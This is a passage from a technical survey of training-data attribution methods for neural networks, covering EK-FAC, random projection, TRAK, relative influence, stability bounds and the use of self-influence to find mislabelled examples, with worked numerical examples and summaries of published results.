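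4. For each point to be scored, find the gradient's component along each direction, square it, divide by the mean square plus λ, and add up the results over all directions and layers.

The last step is again to sum cₖ²/(sₖ + λ), but with approximate directions. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) notes, for a vision-language model, that the curvature statistics need to be estimated only once. Each point then takes one gradient and a few matrix multiplications, so the compute needed to score a whole dataset grows in proportion to n.

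EK-FAC scores can rank training points, but dividing them by n doesn't give leverages. The exact self-influence of a training point can't exceed n, but an EK-FAC score can, because EK-FAC divides each squared component by its own mean square and ignores any remaining correlation between directions. If step 3 uses the training gradients themselves, the average undamped score equals the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters and a million examples, that is a thousand times the exact maximum.

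Evidence on EK-FAC's accuracy in language models is mixed, and nearly all of it concerns a training text's influence on other texts. In their paper on *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared predicted outputs with those of 400 retrained models. The rank correlation was 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.98 for a method that differentiates through the entire training run. In a small test on Pythia-2.8B, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) found that EK-FAC performed poorly and that repeating the computation with the same settings sometimes changed the result.

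Some projects save computation by fitting EK-FAC only to the feed-forward (MLP) layers, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) does. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that this restriction lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 in its tests. Fitting the curvature still took about 1.1 hours, but the comparisons took a quarter less time.

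Memory limits are easing. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, left out EK-FAC for models with 8 billion parameters because it needed too much memory and computation. A year later, Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors (*dattri-LLM*, 2026). Their library can store a and g instead of the full gradient, which saves memory in a layer 4,096 wide for texts of up to 2,048 tokens.

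These tools could compute self-influence, but their published tests don't establish how accurate the scores would be. Quirke and colleagues measure influence on 50 separate test passages, and Liu and colleagues measure speed and memory in their scaling runs. Harilal, Bafghi and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing accuracy in *Influence Estimation in Self-Supervised Learning*. They use EK-FAC to compute a label-free influence score for image encoders and report that it is informative about harmful memorisation.

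Anyone using such a library for self-influence should also check whether it rescales gradients to unit length, as *Bergson* can, because the inner product of a unit vector with itself is always 1. Deng and colleagues point out that the popular method Grad-Cos therefore gives every training point the same self-influence.

### Random projection

Random projection replaces the d entries of a gradient with k random weighted sums of them. If P is a d × k matrix of random numbers, the new feature vector is Pᵀφ, and a k × k matrix built from the projected vectors replaces Q. Building and inverting that matrix takes only nk² + k³ operations, plus up to ndk for the projection. For layers of the form gaᵀ, projecting a and g separately takes fewer operations. Liu and colleagues reduce each to 64 numbers, which leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 per layer.

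The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the usual justification for random projection, doesn't guarantee accurate influence scores. It guarantees only that a k proportional to log n is enough to approximately preserve the lengths of n vectors and the distances between them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, explain that influence depends on the inverse of Q, and projection changes the matrix that needs inverting. They prove that, without damping, projection preserves the scores exactly if k is at least the rank of Q (the number of independent directions in the training gradients) and the projection merges none of those directions. If it merges any, no bound on the percentage error holds for all gradients. In a network with more parameters than examples, the rank is typically about n, so k would have to match the size of the training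 set.

In the two-dimensional example, random projection shrinks the outlier's score far more than the ordinary point's. Without damping, the ordinary point (2, 0) scores 1 and the outlier (0, 0.6) scores 9. After projection onto a single random direction, the ordinary point scores 0.91 on average and the outlier scores 0.82, only 9% of its original score. This happens because the data vary ten times as much along the first axis, so that axis dominates most random projections. In half of all projections, the outlier scores less than 0.09.

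Damping makes projection easier to justify because the score then depends less on the directions that projection tends to lose. Hu and colleagues show that, with damping, the projection dimension k no longer has to match the rank. It has to be on the order of the effective number of parameters divided by ε², where ε sets the permitted error. They also prove that a smaller k fails in the worst case for Gaussian projections, using a self-influence score as the counterexample.

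For self-influence, the guarantee limits the error to ε times the *undamped* score. When the model has more parameters than training examples, that score is n, the number of examples, for every training point. With 5,000 examples and ε = 0.1, the permitted error is 500, so the guarantee is of little use for a point whose damped score is 50.

In experiments on three models with 5,000 training examples each, the error began to fall once k reached roughly the effective number of parameters. It took 10 to 100 times as many dimensions to predict the outputs of retrained models almost as well as possible. Hu and colleagues suggest first choosing λ using a large k and a validation set, then finding a k large enough for that λ. Projecting a and g separately takes less computation per dimension, but their bound then requires a total k proportional to 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

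### TRAK

TRAK combines random projection with the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. Park and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. Replace the network with a linear model whose inputs are the output gradients at the trained parameters.
2. Project the gradients to k dimensions.
3. Apply a simplified leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
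5. Shrink every score towards zero by a fixed amount, setting the smallest ones to exactly zero.

Let Φ be the matrix of projected training gradients and pᵢ the probability that the model gives to the correct label of training point i. Step 3 estimates the influence of point i on a test point z as

φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ).

When z is training point i, the TRAK score becomes hᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where hᵢ is the leverage in the projected features. The factor 1 − pᵢ corresponds to the residual rᵢ in linear regression, so TRAK's self-influence corresponds to rᵢhᵢ, the first-order change in the output when the point is removed.

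The full leave-one-out formula also divides by 1 − hᵢ, if we ignore the probability weights that TRAK drops too. Park and colleagues omit the denominator because it had little effect in their experiments. That is plausible when k is much smaller than n, since the average leverage is k/n. With k = 4,096 and 50,000 examples, the average is 0.08, and dividing by 1 − hᵢ raises a typical score by 9%. With 5,000 examples, the average is 0.82, and dividing multiplies a typical score by 5.5.

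Omitting the denominator, 1 − leverage, from TRAK's self-influence score can reverse a ranking when leverage is high. A point with leverage 0.9 and 1 − p = 0.1 scores 0.09, below the 0.15 of a point with leverage 0.3 and 1 − p = 0.5. Dividing by 1 − leverage changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.21.

Averaging over models can also keep a mislabelled example's self-influence from falling close to 0. Suppose each model trains on half the data and memorises any wrong labels it sees. A mislabelled example then has 1 − p near 0 in the models that trained on it and near 1 in the others, so the average is about 0.5. In a single model trained on all the data, 1 − p would be near 0, and so would the example's self-influence.

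Training the models takes the most computation. Park and colleagues report that TRAK uses less than a hundredth of the computation of the best earlier method, which needs thousands of training runs, and predicts the outputs of retrained models about as well. Deng and colleagues ran the same test in three larger settings, where only TRAK with several models gave useful predictions.

### What projection does to self-influence

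Without damping, leverages sum to the number of features. If d is smaller than n, projecting the features from d to k dimensions therefore cuts the average leverage from d/n to k/n. The hat matrix entries hᵢⱼ that link different points shrink less. Since hᵢ = Σⱼ hᵢⱼ², the typical size of hᵢⱼ is √(hᵢ/n), so multiplying hᵢ by k/d multiplies a typical hᵢⱼ by only √(k/d). At k/d = 0.01, self-influence drops to 1% of its original value and influence on other points drops to 10%.

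Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that the same scaling holds for a broad class of models. Their main results require fewer parameters than examples. They define influence as the leave-one-out change in the model's output, and compare self-influence, where the training point is its own test point, with influence on a test point unrelated to the training data.

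The three approximations in TRAK have very different effects. Linearising the model causes an error as large as the influence itself in both cases, although large influences remain much larger than small ones. The leave-one-out approximation has a relative error that vanishes as n grows. Tong and colleagues analyse the version that keeps the 1 − hᵢ denominator. Projection then shrinks self-influence by a factor of order k/d, but influence on unrelated points by only √(k/d).

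They checked this by simulating a three-class problem with 100 inputs and 200 parameters. The table shows the ratio of the weakest self-influences to the strongest influences on unrelated points. A ratio above 1 means the two groups hardly overlap.

| Influence estimate | Self-influence, 5% quantile | Unrelated influence, 95% quantile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, by refitting | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
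| Linearised | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| With leave-one-out formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected, k/d = 0.75 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected, k/d = 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected, k/d = 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected, k/d = 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearisation inflates both columns by 60 to 80%, so it changes their ratio little. Projection lowers the ratio, which falls below 1 somewhere between k/d = 0.5 and 0.25. In theory, the two groups stay separate if k is much larger than d/‖β*‖², where β* is the true parameter vector. In the simulation, d/‖β*‖² is only 2, yet the groups already overlap at k = 50, so the condition doesn't help much in choosing k.

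Averaging the scores of M models with independent projections relaxes the condition, because Mk replaces k in it. TRAK instead averages the 1 − p terms and the gradient terms separately and multiplies the two averages. Tong and colleagues show that this adds a bias that generally remains no matter how many models are used.

Projection can still largely preserve the order of the self-influence scores. If it multiplied every score by exactly k/d, the ranking would stay the same. It comes close to this when the training gradients vary equally in all directions. Each projected leverage is then the original multiplied by a random fraction with mean k/d, and for k much smaller than d, the relative spread of that fraction is about √(2/k). At k = 4,096 the spread is about 2%, so only points with very similar scores would change places.

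Real gradients are far from this ideal. Tong and colleagues assume that the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the gradient matrix are of the same order, but Li and colleagues measured a ratio of about 271,000 in a ResNet-18. When the eigenvalues differ this much, projection shrinks the scores unevenly, as in the two-dimensional example. The scores of points that are unusual along low-variance directions shrink the most.

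It is unclear from the experiments how much this matters. Tong and colleagues also tested a linear classifier with 1,800 parameters on CIFAR-10, but they measured agreement between rankings only for unrelated test images, not for self-influence. For 74 of 100 test images, the linearised scores correctly identified which of 100 training images would most improve the prediction if removed. With projection to 1,350, 900 and 450 dimensions, that number fell to 68, 44 and 26.

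When a network has more parameters than examples, its undamped leverages are typically all 1. Projecting to k < n dimensions lowers their average to k/n, not k/d. The projected scores differ from point to point although the originals did not, so the ranking comes from the projection itself. Tong and colleagues give a preliminary analysis of this case with ridge damping, but it relies on the same assumption about the eigenvalues.

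Repeating the calculation with a second random projection would show how much of a ranking is due to chance, but it wouldn't reveal the uneven shrinkage, which affects every projection in the same way. In the two-dimensional example, even the average over all projections ranks the outlier below the ordinary point.

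## How self-influence limits influence on other predictions

A training point's self-influence also limits how much it can affect predictions elsewhere. Let z be a test point and i a training point, and write them in whitened form, with ψ = Q⁻¹ᐟ²φ. The influence of i on z is then an inner product:

φ(z)ᵀQ⁻¹φᵢ = ψ(z) · ψᵢ = √SI(z) × √SI(zᵢ) × cos,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two whitened vectors. A cosine is never larger than 1 in absolute value, so

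|φ(z)ᵀQ⁻¹φᵢ| ≤ √(SI(z) × SI(zᵢ)).

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In linear regression, dividing by n turns it into |hᵢⱼ| ≤ √(hᵢhⱼ). Wood beams 4 and 1 have leverages of 0.604 and 0.418, so the entry for the pair can be at most 0.50 in absolute value, and it is −0.274.

Most influences are far below the limit. With λ = 0, the mean square of point i's influence over the n training points is

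(1/n) Σⱼ (φⱼᵀQ⁻¹φᵢ)² = φᵢᵀQ⁻¹QQ⁻¹φᵢ = SI(zᵢ).

The square root of a point's self-influence is its root-mean-square influence on the training set, and at most one training point in 100 can receive more than ten times that much influence from it. Self-influence averages p, the number of features, so the upper limit on influence between a typical pair of points is about √p times the typical influence, or ten times with 100 features.

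A low-scoring training point can still matter for a very unfamiliar test point, because SI(z) is large for such a point. The inequality also limits only the first-order estimate. For beam 4's effect on beam 1, the limit is 0.50 times beam 4's residual of 0.17, or 0.085. Removing beam 4 and refitting moves beam 1's fitted value by 0.118, which exceeds that limit. Dividing the limit by 1 − h₄ gives 0.22, a valid limit for the refit.

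### Relative influence

A training point with high self-influence has a long whitened vector, so it can have a large inner product with many test points that have little in common. The two-dimensional example, with the same Q as before, shows this.

| Training point | Self-influence | Influence on (2, 0.2) | Influence on (−2, 0.2) | Relative influence on (2, 0.2) | Relative influence on (−2, 0.2) |
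|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.6) | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0.2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (−2, 0.2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

The outlier (0, 0.6) has the most influence on both test points, more than training points identical to them. Dividing each influence by the square root of the training point's self-influence ranks the identical points first.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, proposed this division and called the result ℓ-relative influence. They derive it from a constraint. Suppose we may change the weight of one training point by ε, and want to change the loss at z as much as possible without changing the model's losses much overall. To first order, the loss at z changes by |ε| times the influence. The mean squared change in loss across the data is ε²SI(zᵢ), by the same identity as above. Capping that at δ² allows |ε| to be at most δ/√SI(zᵢ), so the best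 training point is the one with the largest

|φ(z)ᵀQ⁻¹φᵢ| / √SI(zᵢ).

Here φ is the gradient of the loss, and Barshan and colleagues use the Fisher matrix for Q. For a given test point, this ranks training points by the cosine between whitened vectors. A variant, θ-relative influence, caps the change in the parameters instead. It gave similar results but depends on the units of the parameters.

To test how often the same examples recur, Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Ordinary influence functions returned only 2,704 different images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.17. Relative influence returned 8,776 different images, with an average probability of 0.94. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the number of different images rose from 2,279 to 8,336.

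They also retrained the digit classifier without the top image for each of 100 test images.

| How the removed image was chosen | Rise in loss at the test image | Change in parameters | Overall change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| ℓ-relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The images chosen by relative influence had about four fifths as much effect on the test image as those chosen by ordinary influence, and about a thirteenth as much effect on the training losses. The difference in the effect on the test image is smaller than the standard errors. The method tries to maximise the ratio of the effect on the test image to the effect on the training losses, and the results for this ratio are less favourable. Calculated separately for each test image, the ratio averaged 0.027 (standard error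 0.010) for relative influence and 0.016 (standard error 0.008) for ordinary influence.

### What the division loses

Relative influence no longer estimates the effect of removing a training point. In a model with one output, dividing by √SI(zᵢ) cancels the size of the residual in the loss gradient and leaves only its sign. A point that the model fits almost perfectly can then rank first, although removing it would change almost nothing. Koh and Liang had seen the same problem when they left the training loss out of their influence scores.

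The theory for further training doesn't support the division either. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) shows that the plain inner product of two gradients is the first-order effect of training a little longer on one example, while the cosine has no such derivation.

Someone looking for faulty data may also want the outliers that relative influence pushes down, so Barshan and colleagues suggest looking at both the ordinary and the relative influence lists. They wanted intuitive explanations but didn't run a user study. In one of their examples, a network classifies the surname Vasyukov as Russian. The ordinary list contains Russian names that the network mistakes for Japanese, and the relative list contains Russian names ending in "kov".

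Relative influence also takes more computation, since it needs the self-influence of every training point, while ordinary influence needs only one multiplication by the inverse matrix per test point. Barshan and colleagues used K-FAC-style approximations for the denominators. Heavy damping removes the extra computation, because relative influence then ranks points by the ordinary cosine between gradients. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses that cosine partly to avoid inverting a large matrix. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* makes a similar correction without gradients. Its raw scores are covariances between losses, which high-variance points can dominate, so it also reports correlations.

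### Normalised scores in language and music models

Normalising helped in language models even on a test that should have favoured the outliers. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched for the passages that led an 8-billion-parameter model to its answers to factual questions. They scaled each corrected gradient to length 1, which they note is equivalent to ℓ-relative influence. To test a retrieved passage, they trained the model on it for one more step and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

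Among 365 million web passages, the top results by inner product raised that probability by only 0.04% on average. With normalisation, the average increase was 1.95%. Without normalisation, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages, which tend to have large gradients.

Chang and colleagues found the improvement somewhat surprising, since normalisation plays down passages that influence predictions in general, including the answer in question. They conclude that normalisation removes noise. Their optimiser, Adafactor, may also contribute. It normally limits the size of each update, so a passage with a very large gradient may not have a proportionally large effect.

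A highly ranked passage doesn't necessarily contain the fact. In a smaller test, sentences that state the fact outright raised the probability by 0.52%, while the method's choices raised it by 0.90%. *Under the Influence* (2026) trained models with and without the data that taught a particular property, and also found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property.

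The same examples can also recur for reasons other than long gradients. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned four music models on 30,000 ten-second clips and scored every clip's influence on 480 generated pieces. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the clips' average scores over all the pieces. With inner products, this share was between 11% and 40%, depending on the model, and it was almost the same with cosines, so normalising hardly reduced it.

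The generated pieces' gradients partly share a direction, and a clip whose gradient points that way scores well for nearly all of them, whatever its length. Methods that multiply by an inverse matrix reduce this effect more, probably because they divide by the large variance along common directions. The share was 6–13% for LoGra, the projection method from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), and about 2% for TRAK with light damping. Chang and colleagues also target shared directions, by including gradients from the test questions in their matrix.

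Han and colleagues also report that a clip's average score is almost uncorrelated with the length of its gradient. This is weaker evidence against the outlier explanation, because self-influence limits the size of a clip's scores but does not determine their average. A long gradient can produce large positive scores for some pieces and large negative ones for others. These cancel in the average, but the clip would still top many lists.

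### How far an attribution can move

The limit on influence also appears in a bound on how stable influence scores are. Li and colleagues ask how far a score could move if the training data had been slightly different. Their method, Natural W-TRAK, replaces the single score φ(z)ᵀQ⁻¹φᵢ with an interval, the score ± εL. (They leave out TRAK's factor 1 − pᵢ.)

The radius ε limits how different the training data may be. Li and colleagues measure this difference by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that data must move to turn one distribution into the other. They measure the distance between two points after whitening, as ‖ψ(z) − ψ(z′)‖. L is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the score can change per unit of distance.

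The bound on L takes five steps. Let a be the whitened test point and b the whitened training point i.

1. Mix a small amount of data at some point into the training distribution, and let ψ be that point after whitening. This changes Q, and the score changes at a rate of S(ψ) = (a · ψ)(b · ψ), apart from a minus sign and a constant.
2. Moving data from one place to another changes the score by the difference in S between the two places. If S changes by at most L per unit of distance, a shift of size ε changes the score by at most εL, to first order.
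3. The gradient of S is a(b · ψ) + b(a · ψ).
4. By the triangle and Cauchy–Schwarz inequalities, the length of this gradient is at most 2‖a‖‖b‖‖ψ‖.
5. The lengths ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are √SI(z) and √SI(zᵢ), and no training point is longer than R = maxⱼ √SI(zⱼ). So L ≤ 2 √SI(z) √SI(zᵢ) R.

The half-width of the interval is therefore 2εR times the Cauchy–Schwarz limit for the pair, so the interval excludes zero only if the absolute value of the cosine between the whitened vectors exceeds 2εR. A large score from an outlier has a wide interval, and whether its sign is certain depends on the cosine, the same quantity that relative influence ranks by.

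### What the bound guarantees

Li and colleagues describe self-influence as "precisely the Lipschitz constant" that governs stability, but their proof gives only an upper bound, and one made of three square roots. The exact constant over all points with ‖ψ‖ ≤ R is

R(‖a‖‖b‖ + |a · b|).

This equals their bound when a and b are parallel and is half of it when they are perpendicular. In the two-dimensional example, the outlier (0, 0.6) makes R equal to 3. For the points (2, 0.2) and (−2, 0.2), the bound is then 12 and the exact constant is 6. The score itself is a · b, so the tighter value requires no extra computation.

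If Q stays fixed, point i's influence on a test point changes by at most √SI(zᵢ) per unit of whitened distance that the test point moves. This bound is exact, and the influence changes at this maximum rate when the test point moves parallel to ψᵢ.

The guarantee also requires that a shift keep all the data within distance R, because S is quadratic and gets steeper without limit further from the origin. A tiny amount of data placed much further out could move a score by more than εL. Li and colleagues also cap SI(z) at twice the largest training score. For very unfamiliar test points, this cap makes the interval narrower than the proof allows, although they call it conservative.

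The calculation also keeps every feature vector fixed and changes only Q, although retraining on different data would change the gradients too. Li and colleagues include that effect in a separate method for convex models. They criticise earlier work for omitting it, because the resulting error is of the same order as ε.

### The ResNet-18 results

Li and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, training only its last layer on CIFAR-10. They compared their intervals with ones based on Euclidean distance between feature vectors. An appendix repeats part of the experiment with fewer images.

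| | 50,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number of Q | 2.71 × 10⁵ | 1.85 × 10⁵ |
| L, Euclidean distance | 7.71 × 10⁷ | 1.48 × 10⁹ |
| L, whitened distance | 1.01 × 10⁶ | 4.89 × 10⁵ |
| Reported reduction | 76-fold | 3,015-fold |
| Square root of the condition number | 521 | 430 |
| Pairs certified, Euclidean | 0% | not reported |
| Pairs certified, whitened | 68.7% | not reported |

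The condition number is the largest eigenvalue of Q divided by the smallest. Here it depends directly on the damping, λ = 10⁻⁴. With cross-entropy loss, the ten class entries of the last-layer gradient sum to zero for each of the 513 input features. The gradients are therefore always zero along at least 513 of the 5,130 directions, so the smallest eigenvalue of Q is λ. The largest must be about 27. Raising λ to 10⁻³ would lower the condition number to about 27,000 without changing the network. Li and colleagues also report that Euclidean distance amplifies sensitivity 10,000-fold, which is exactly 1/λ, but they attribute this to the poorly conditioned features of deep networks.

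The 76-fold reduction compares values of L in different units, one per unit of Euclidean distance and the other per unit of whitened distance. If we multiplied every feature by ten and adjusted λ to match, the whitened L would stay the same and the Euclidean L would fall by a factor of ten. The reduction would then be 7.6-fold, even though the scores and their stability hadn't changed.

The same radius ε also allows different shifts under the two distances. With whitened distance, data can move up to 5.2ε in Euclidean terms along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, but only ε/100 along an empty one. The intervals are narrower partly because whitened distance rules out most of the movement that made the Euclidean intervals wide. This restriction may be sensible if real changes in data follow the existing variation, but it doesn't make the TRAK scores themselves more stable.

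Li and colleagues predict that the reduction grows as the square root of the condition number, which would make it about 500-fold here. The observed reduction is roughly seven times smaller than predicted in one run and seven times larger in the other. Whitening lengthens a vector by a factor of at most 1/√λ = 100, so the true Euclidean constant can't be more than 100 times the true whitened one. A 3,015-fold reduction must therefore come from a loose bound. Multiplying the whitened bound from the smaller run by 100 gives a valid Euclidean bound of 4.89 × 10⁷, 30 times tighter than the reported one. The square root of the condition number measures how much the conversion between the two distances varies with direction, not the size of the reduction.

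The 68.7% is hard to interpret because neither the text nor the table gives the radius ε used to compute it. Li and colleagues count a ranking as certified when the intervals don't overlap. Under either distance, every ranking without ties passes this test if ε is small enough, and none pass if it is too large. A Euclidean certificate would therefore also reach 68.7% at some smaller radius.

The reported constants give a rough idea of which radii would be useful. With the cap on test points, L can't exceed 2√2R³, so R must be at least 71 in the larger run. If the gradients average to zero, as they do at a minimum of the loss, removing the most extreme training image would shift the distribution by at least about 71/50,000 = 0.0014. With that shift as the radius ε, 2εR is 0.2, so the sign of an attribution is certain only if the whitened cosine exceeds 0.2. With 4,617 usable directions and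 little damping, a typical cosine would be about 0.015. Stronger damping would raise it, but many attributions could still change sign when one image is removed.

Li and colleagues remove highly ranked training points and retrain. On handwritten digits, this raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random points. On CIFAR-10, it didn't consistently lower accuracy, which they attribute to outliers, ambiguous images and wrong labels among the most influential points. They don't test the intervals by changing the training data and checking whether the scores stay inside them.

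## Finding mislabelled and atypical examples

Checking every label in a large training set by hand is impractical, so a common shortcut is to rank the examples by self-influence and inspect those with the highest scores. This works well in some tests where researchers flip labels at random, but it did much worse in a test on real annotators' mistakes. Some high-scoring examples are also correctly labelled examples that the model needs.

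### Why a wrong label raises the score

A wrong label changes the loss-gradient score through the residual, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label. Suppose an image classifier with ten classes gives a photograph of a frog a probability of 0.91 for "frog" and 0.01 for each other class. Let p be the vector of these probabilities, y the vector with a 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere, and a the learned features that feed into the last layer. With cross-entropy, the loss gradient for the last layer's weights is (p − y)aᵀ, and its squared length is ‖p − y‖²‖a‖². The first factor is 0.009 if the recorded label is "frog" and 1.81 if it is "truck", so the wrong label makes the squared length about 200 times as large. Multiplying by Q⁻¹ changes that ratio, but the score still depends on the label.

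Leverage on the features a is the same under both labels, so it can't identify the flipped one. But human annotators probably make more mistakes on blurred or ambiguous images, which may also have unusual features. Leverage could then find more labelling errors than random selection would, but only because it finds unusual images.

### Labels that the network has learned

The loss-gradient score can't identify a mislabelled example once the network has learned the wrong label. A large network can reach a probability of almost 1 for every recorded label, right or wrong, which makes p − y close to zero for every example.

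| | Early | Middle | Final | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label: probability p | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 | |
| Correct label: (1 − p)² | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Wrong label: probability p | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.999 | |
| Wrong label: (1 − p)² | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.000001 | 1.32 |

Scores from the final model don't distinguish the two images, but the sum over checkpoints is about 130 times as high for the one with the wrong label, because the network took longer to learn that label. This is why TracIn sums over checkpoints. The checkpoints have to include some from before the network learned the wrong labels.

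Detectors that don't use gradients can also rely on either the final model or several checkpoints. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes one of each kind. "Small loss" ranks examples by their loss under the final model, so it has the same weakness as the final gradient. "Area under the margin" adds up, over several checkpoints, how far the model scores the recorded label above the alternatives.

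Another way around the problem is to judge each label with a model that wasn't trained on it. Confident learning does this by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others. The leave-one-out residual serves the same purpose, and in least squares it can be computed without retraining. One can also limit the model so that it can't learn the wrong labels.

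### The CIFAR-10 test

Li and colleagues took this last approach, perhaps unintentionally, in their test with 10% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped. They trained only the last layer, so the model had little capacity to memorise the 5,000 wrong labels among the 50,000 images, and many of the mislabelled images would have kept a large residual.

The AUROC of 0.970 means a randomly chosen flipped image scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 97% of the time. Average precision, which measures how well the ranking concentrates flipped images at the top, was 0.796, compared with 0.10 for a random order. On average, the flipped images scored 5.12 times as high as the clean ones, so they accounted for about 36% of the total self-influence despite making up only a tenth of the data.

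The top 20% of the ranking contained 94.1% of the flipped labels, or 4,705 flips among 10,000 images. An inspector checking those images would find a flipped label on about 47% of them. The highest possible figure was 50%, since there were only 5,000 flips. Of the other 40,000 images, 295 (0.7%) had flipped labels.

These figures depend heavily on the error rate. To find 94.1% of the flipped labels, the inspector also had to look at 5,295 of the 45,000 clean images, or 11.8%. If only 1% of the labels were wrong and the score separated the groups equally well, finding the same share would mean inspecting about 6,300 images to catch 470 errors, so only 7% of the inspected images would be mislabelled.

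Li and colleagues don't report how well ranking by loss would have done. In this setting it could have done nearly as well, because both scores rise as the probability of the recorded label falls. Leverage can make the ranking worse when the flips are random, because it is unrelated to which labels are wrong. For example, a mislabelled image with a squared residual of 1.8 and a leverage of 0.05 has a first-order score r²h of 0.09. A correctly labelled but unusual image with a squared residual of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.25 scores 0.125, so it ranks above the mislabelled image, which ranking by loss would put first.

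Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence is a better guide than the size of the loss because it takes the rest of the training data into account, but they give no numbers for the comparison. They flipped 10% of the labels in four image datasets and measured how many of the flips appeared near the top of the self-influence ranking. They also ranked the MNIST handwritten digits with their original labels and judged 16 of the top 20 images to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous, including 3s that look like 8s and 7s that look like 4s or 9s. This is encouraging, but they don't separate the wrong labels from the merely ambiguous digits, or say how many of the 20 images with the highest loss they would have judged the same way.

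### Unstable attribution as an explanation

Li and colleagues also offer a theory of why the method finds wrong labels. Their bound on how much an influence score can change grows with √SI(zᵢ), so training points with high self-influence have the widest intervals. They conclude that points with unstable attributions are likely to be anomalous, and that this justifies using leverage to clean data.

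Ranking training points by the bound is the same as ranking them by self-influence, so the AUROC of 0.970 can't show that instability is why the ranking works. The bound also holds for the gradients of the last layer's raw outputs, which contain no information about randomly flipped labels, so instability by itself doesn't imply a wrong label.

The residual is a simpler explanation, since a wrong label makes the loss gradient large, which raises both self-influence and the bound. To test the instability theory separately, one could retrain the model on slightly different data and check whether attributions change more for examples with flipped labels than for clean examples with the same loss. Li and colleagues report no such experiment.

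### Comparisons between detectors

If the final gradient vanishes for learned labels, methods that use the training history should do better on networks that fit their training data closely. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this prediction. Its method, f-INE, treats influence as a statistical test. During training, it measures how well the gradient of the example of interest agrees with the gradients of random batches with and without the training example. The easier it is to tell the two sets of measurements apart, the higher the influence. For self-influence, the example of interest is the training example itself.

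Panda and colleagues gave 20% of MNIST's training images wrong labels and trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units. Averaged over the ranking, f-INE found 0.05% more of the wrong labels than TracIn, 3.83% more than influence functions and 13.85% more than TRAK. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and results averaged over three training runs, f-INE again did about as well as TracIn, the other method that follows training, and led TRAK by 10.21% and influence functions by 14.04%. Neither comparison includes plain loss or area under the margin.

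Deng and colleagues got a different ranking in their benchmark. On MNIST, several methods came close to a perfect AUC of 1 for both logistic regression and a small network. With a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, every method did much worse, and only TRAK beat chance. TRAK may have done better because its scores could average up to 50 models, each trained on half the data, which keeps scores from vanishing when a model has learned the wrong labels. That doesn't explain why TracIn failed in this CIFAR-10 test but did well in Panda and colleagues' test.

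*Integrated Influence* (2025) found that all the attribution methods it tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had similar AUCs, with its own slightly ahead. To handle labels the model has learned, its method takes a small step that raises the loss on the example, which partly undoes the fit. It then uses the model's new prediction as a baseline for comparison with the recorded label.

A broader test suggests that the training history isn't always necessary. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compared detectors in 22 settings, with 5,000 training examples from each run. Its "label-swap" score, which uses only the final model, had the highest AUC of all the final-model scores in every setting and did not differ significantly from TracIn's sum over checkpoints (p = 0.33). The vanishing gradient is therefore a problem for the loss-gradient score, but not for every score computed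 from a final model.

### Stability across training runs

A ranking is little use for cleaning data if it changes whenever someone retrains the model. *Make Every Example Count* tested the stability of self-influence rankings on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, using the language model LongT5. It compared rankings across training runs of the same model, across model sizes and across attention mechanisms. Two top-10% lists would share 10% of their examples by chance.

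| Difference between the two models | Layers used | Overlap of the top 10% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation, data order, batch size | First | 78% | 0.78 |
| Initialisation, data order, batch size | Last | 88% | 0.93 |
| 220 million or 770 million parameters | First | 68% | 0.63 |
| 220 million or 770 million parameters | Last | 42% | 0.43 |
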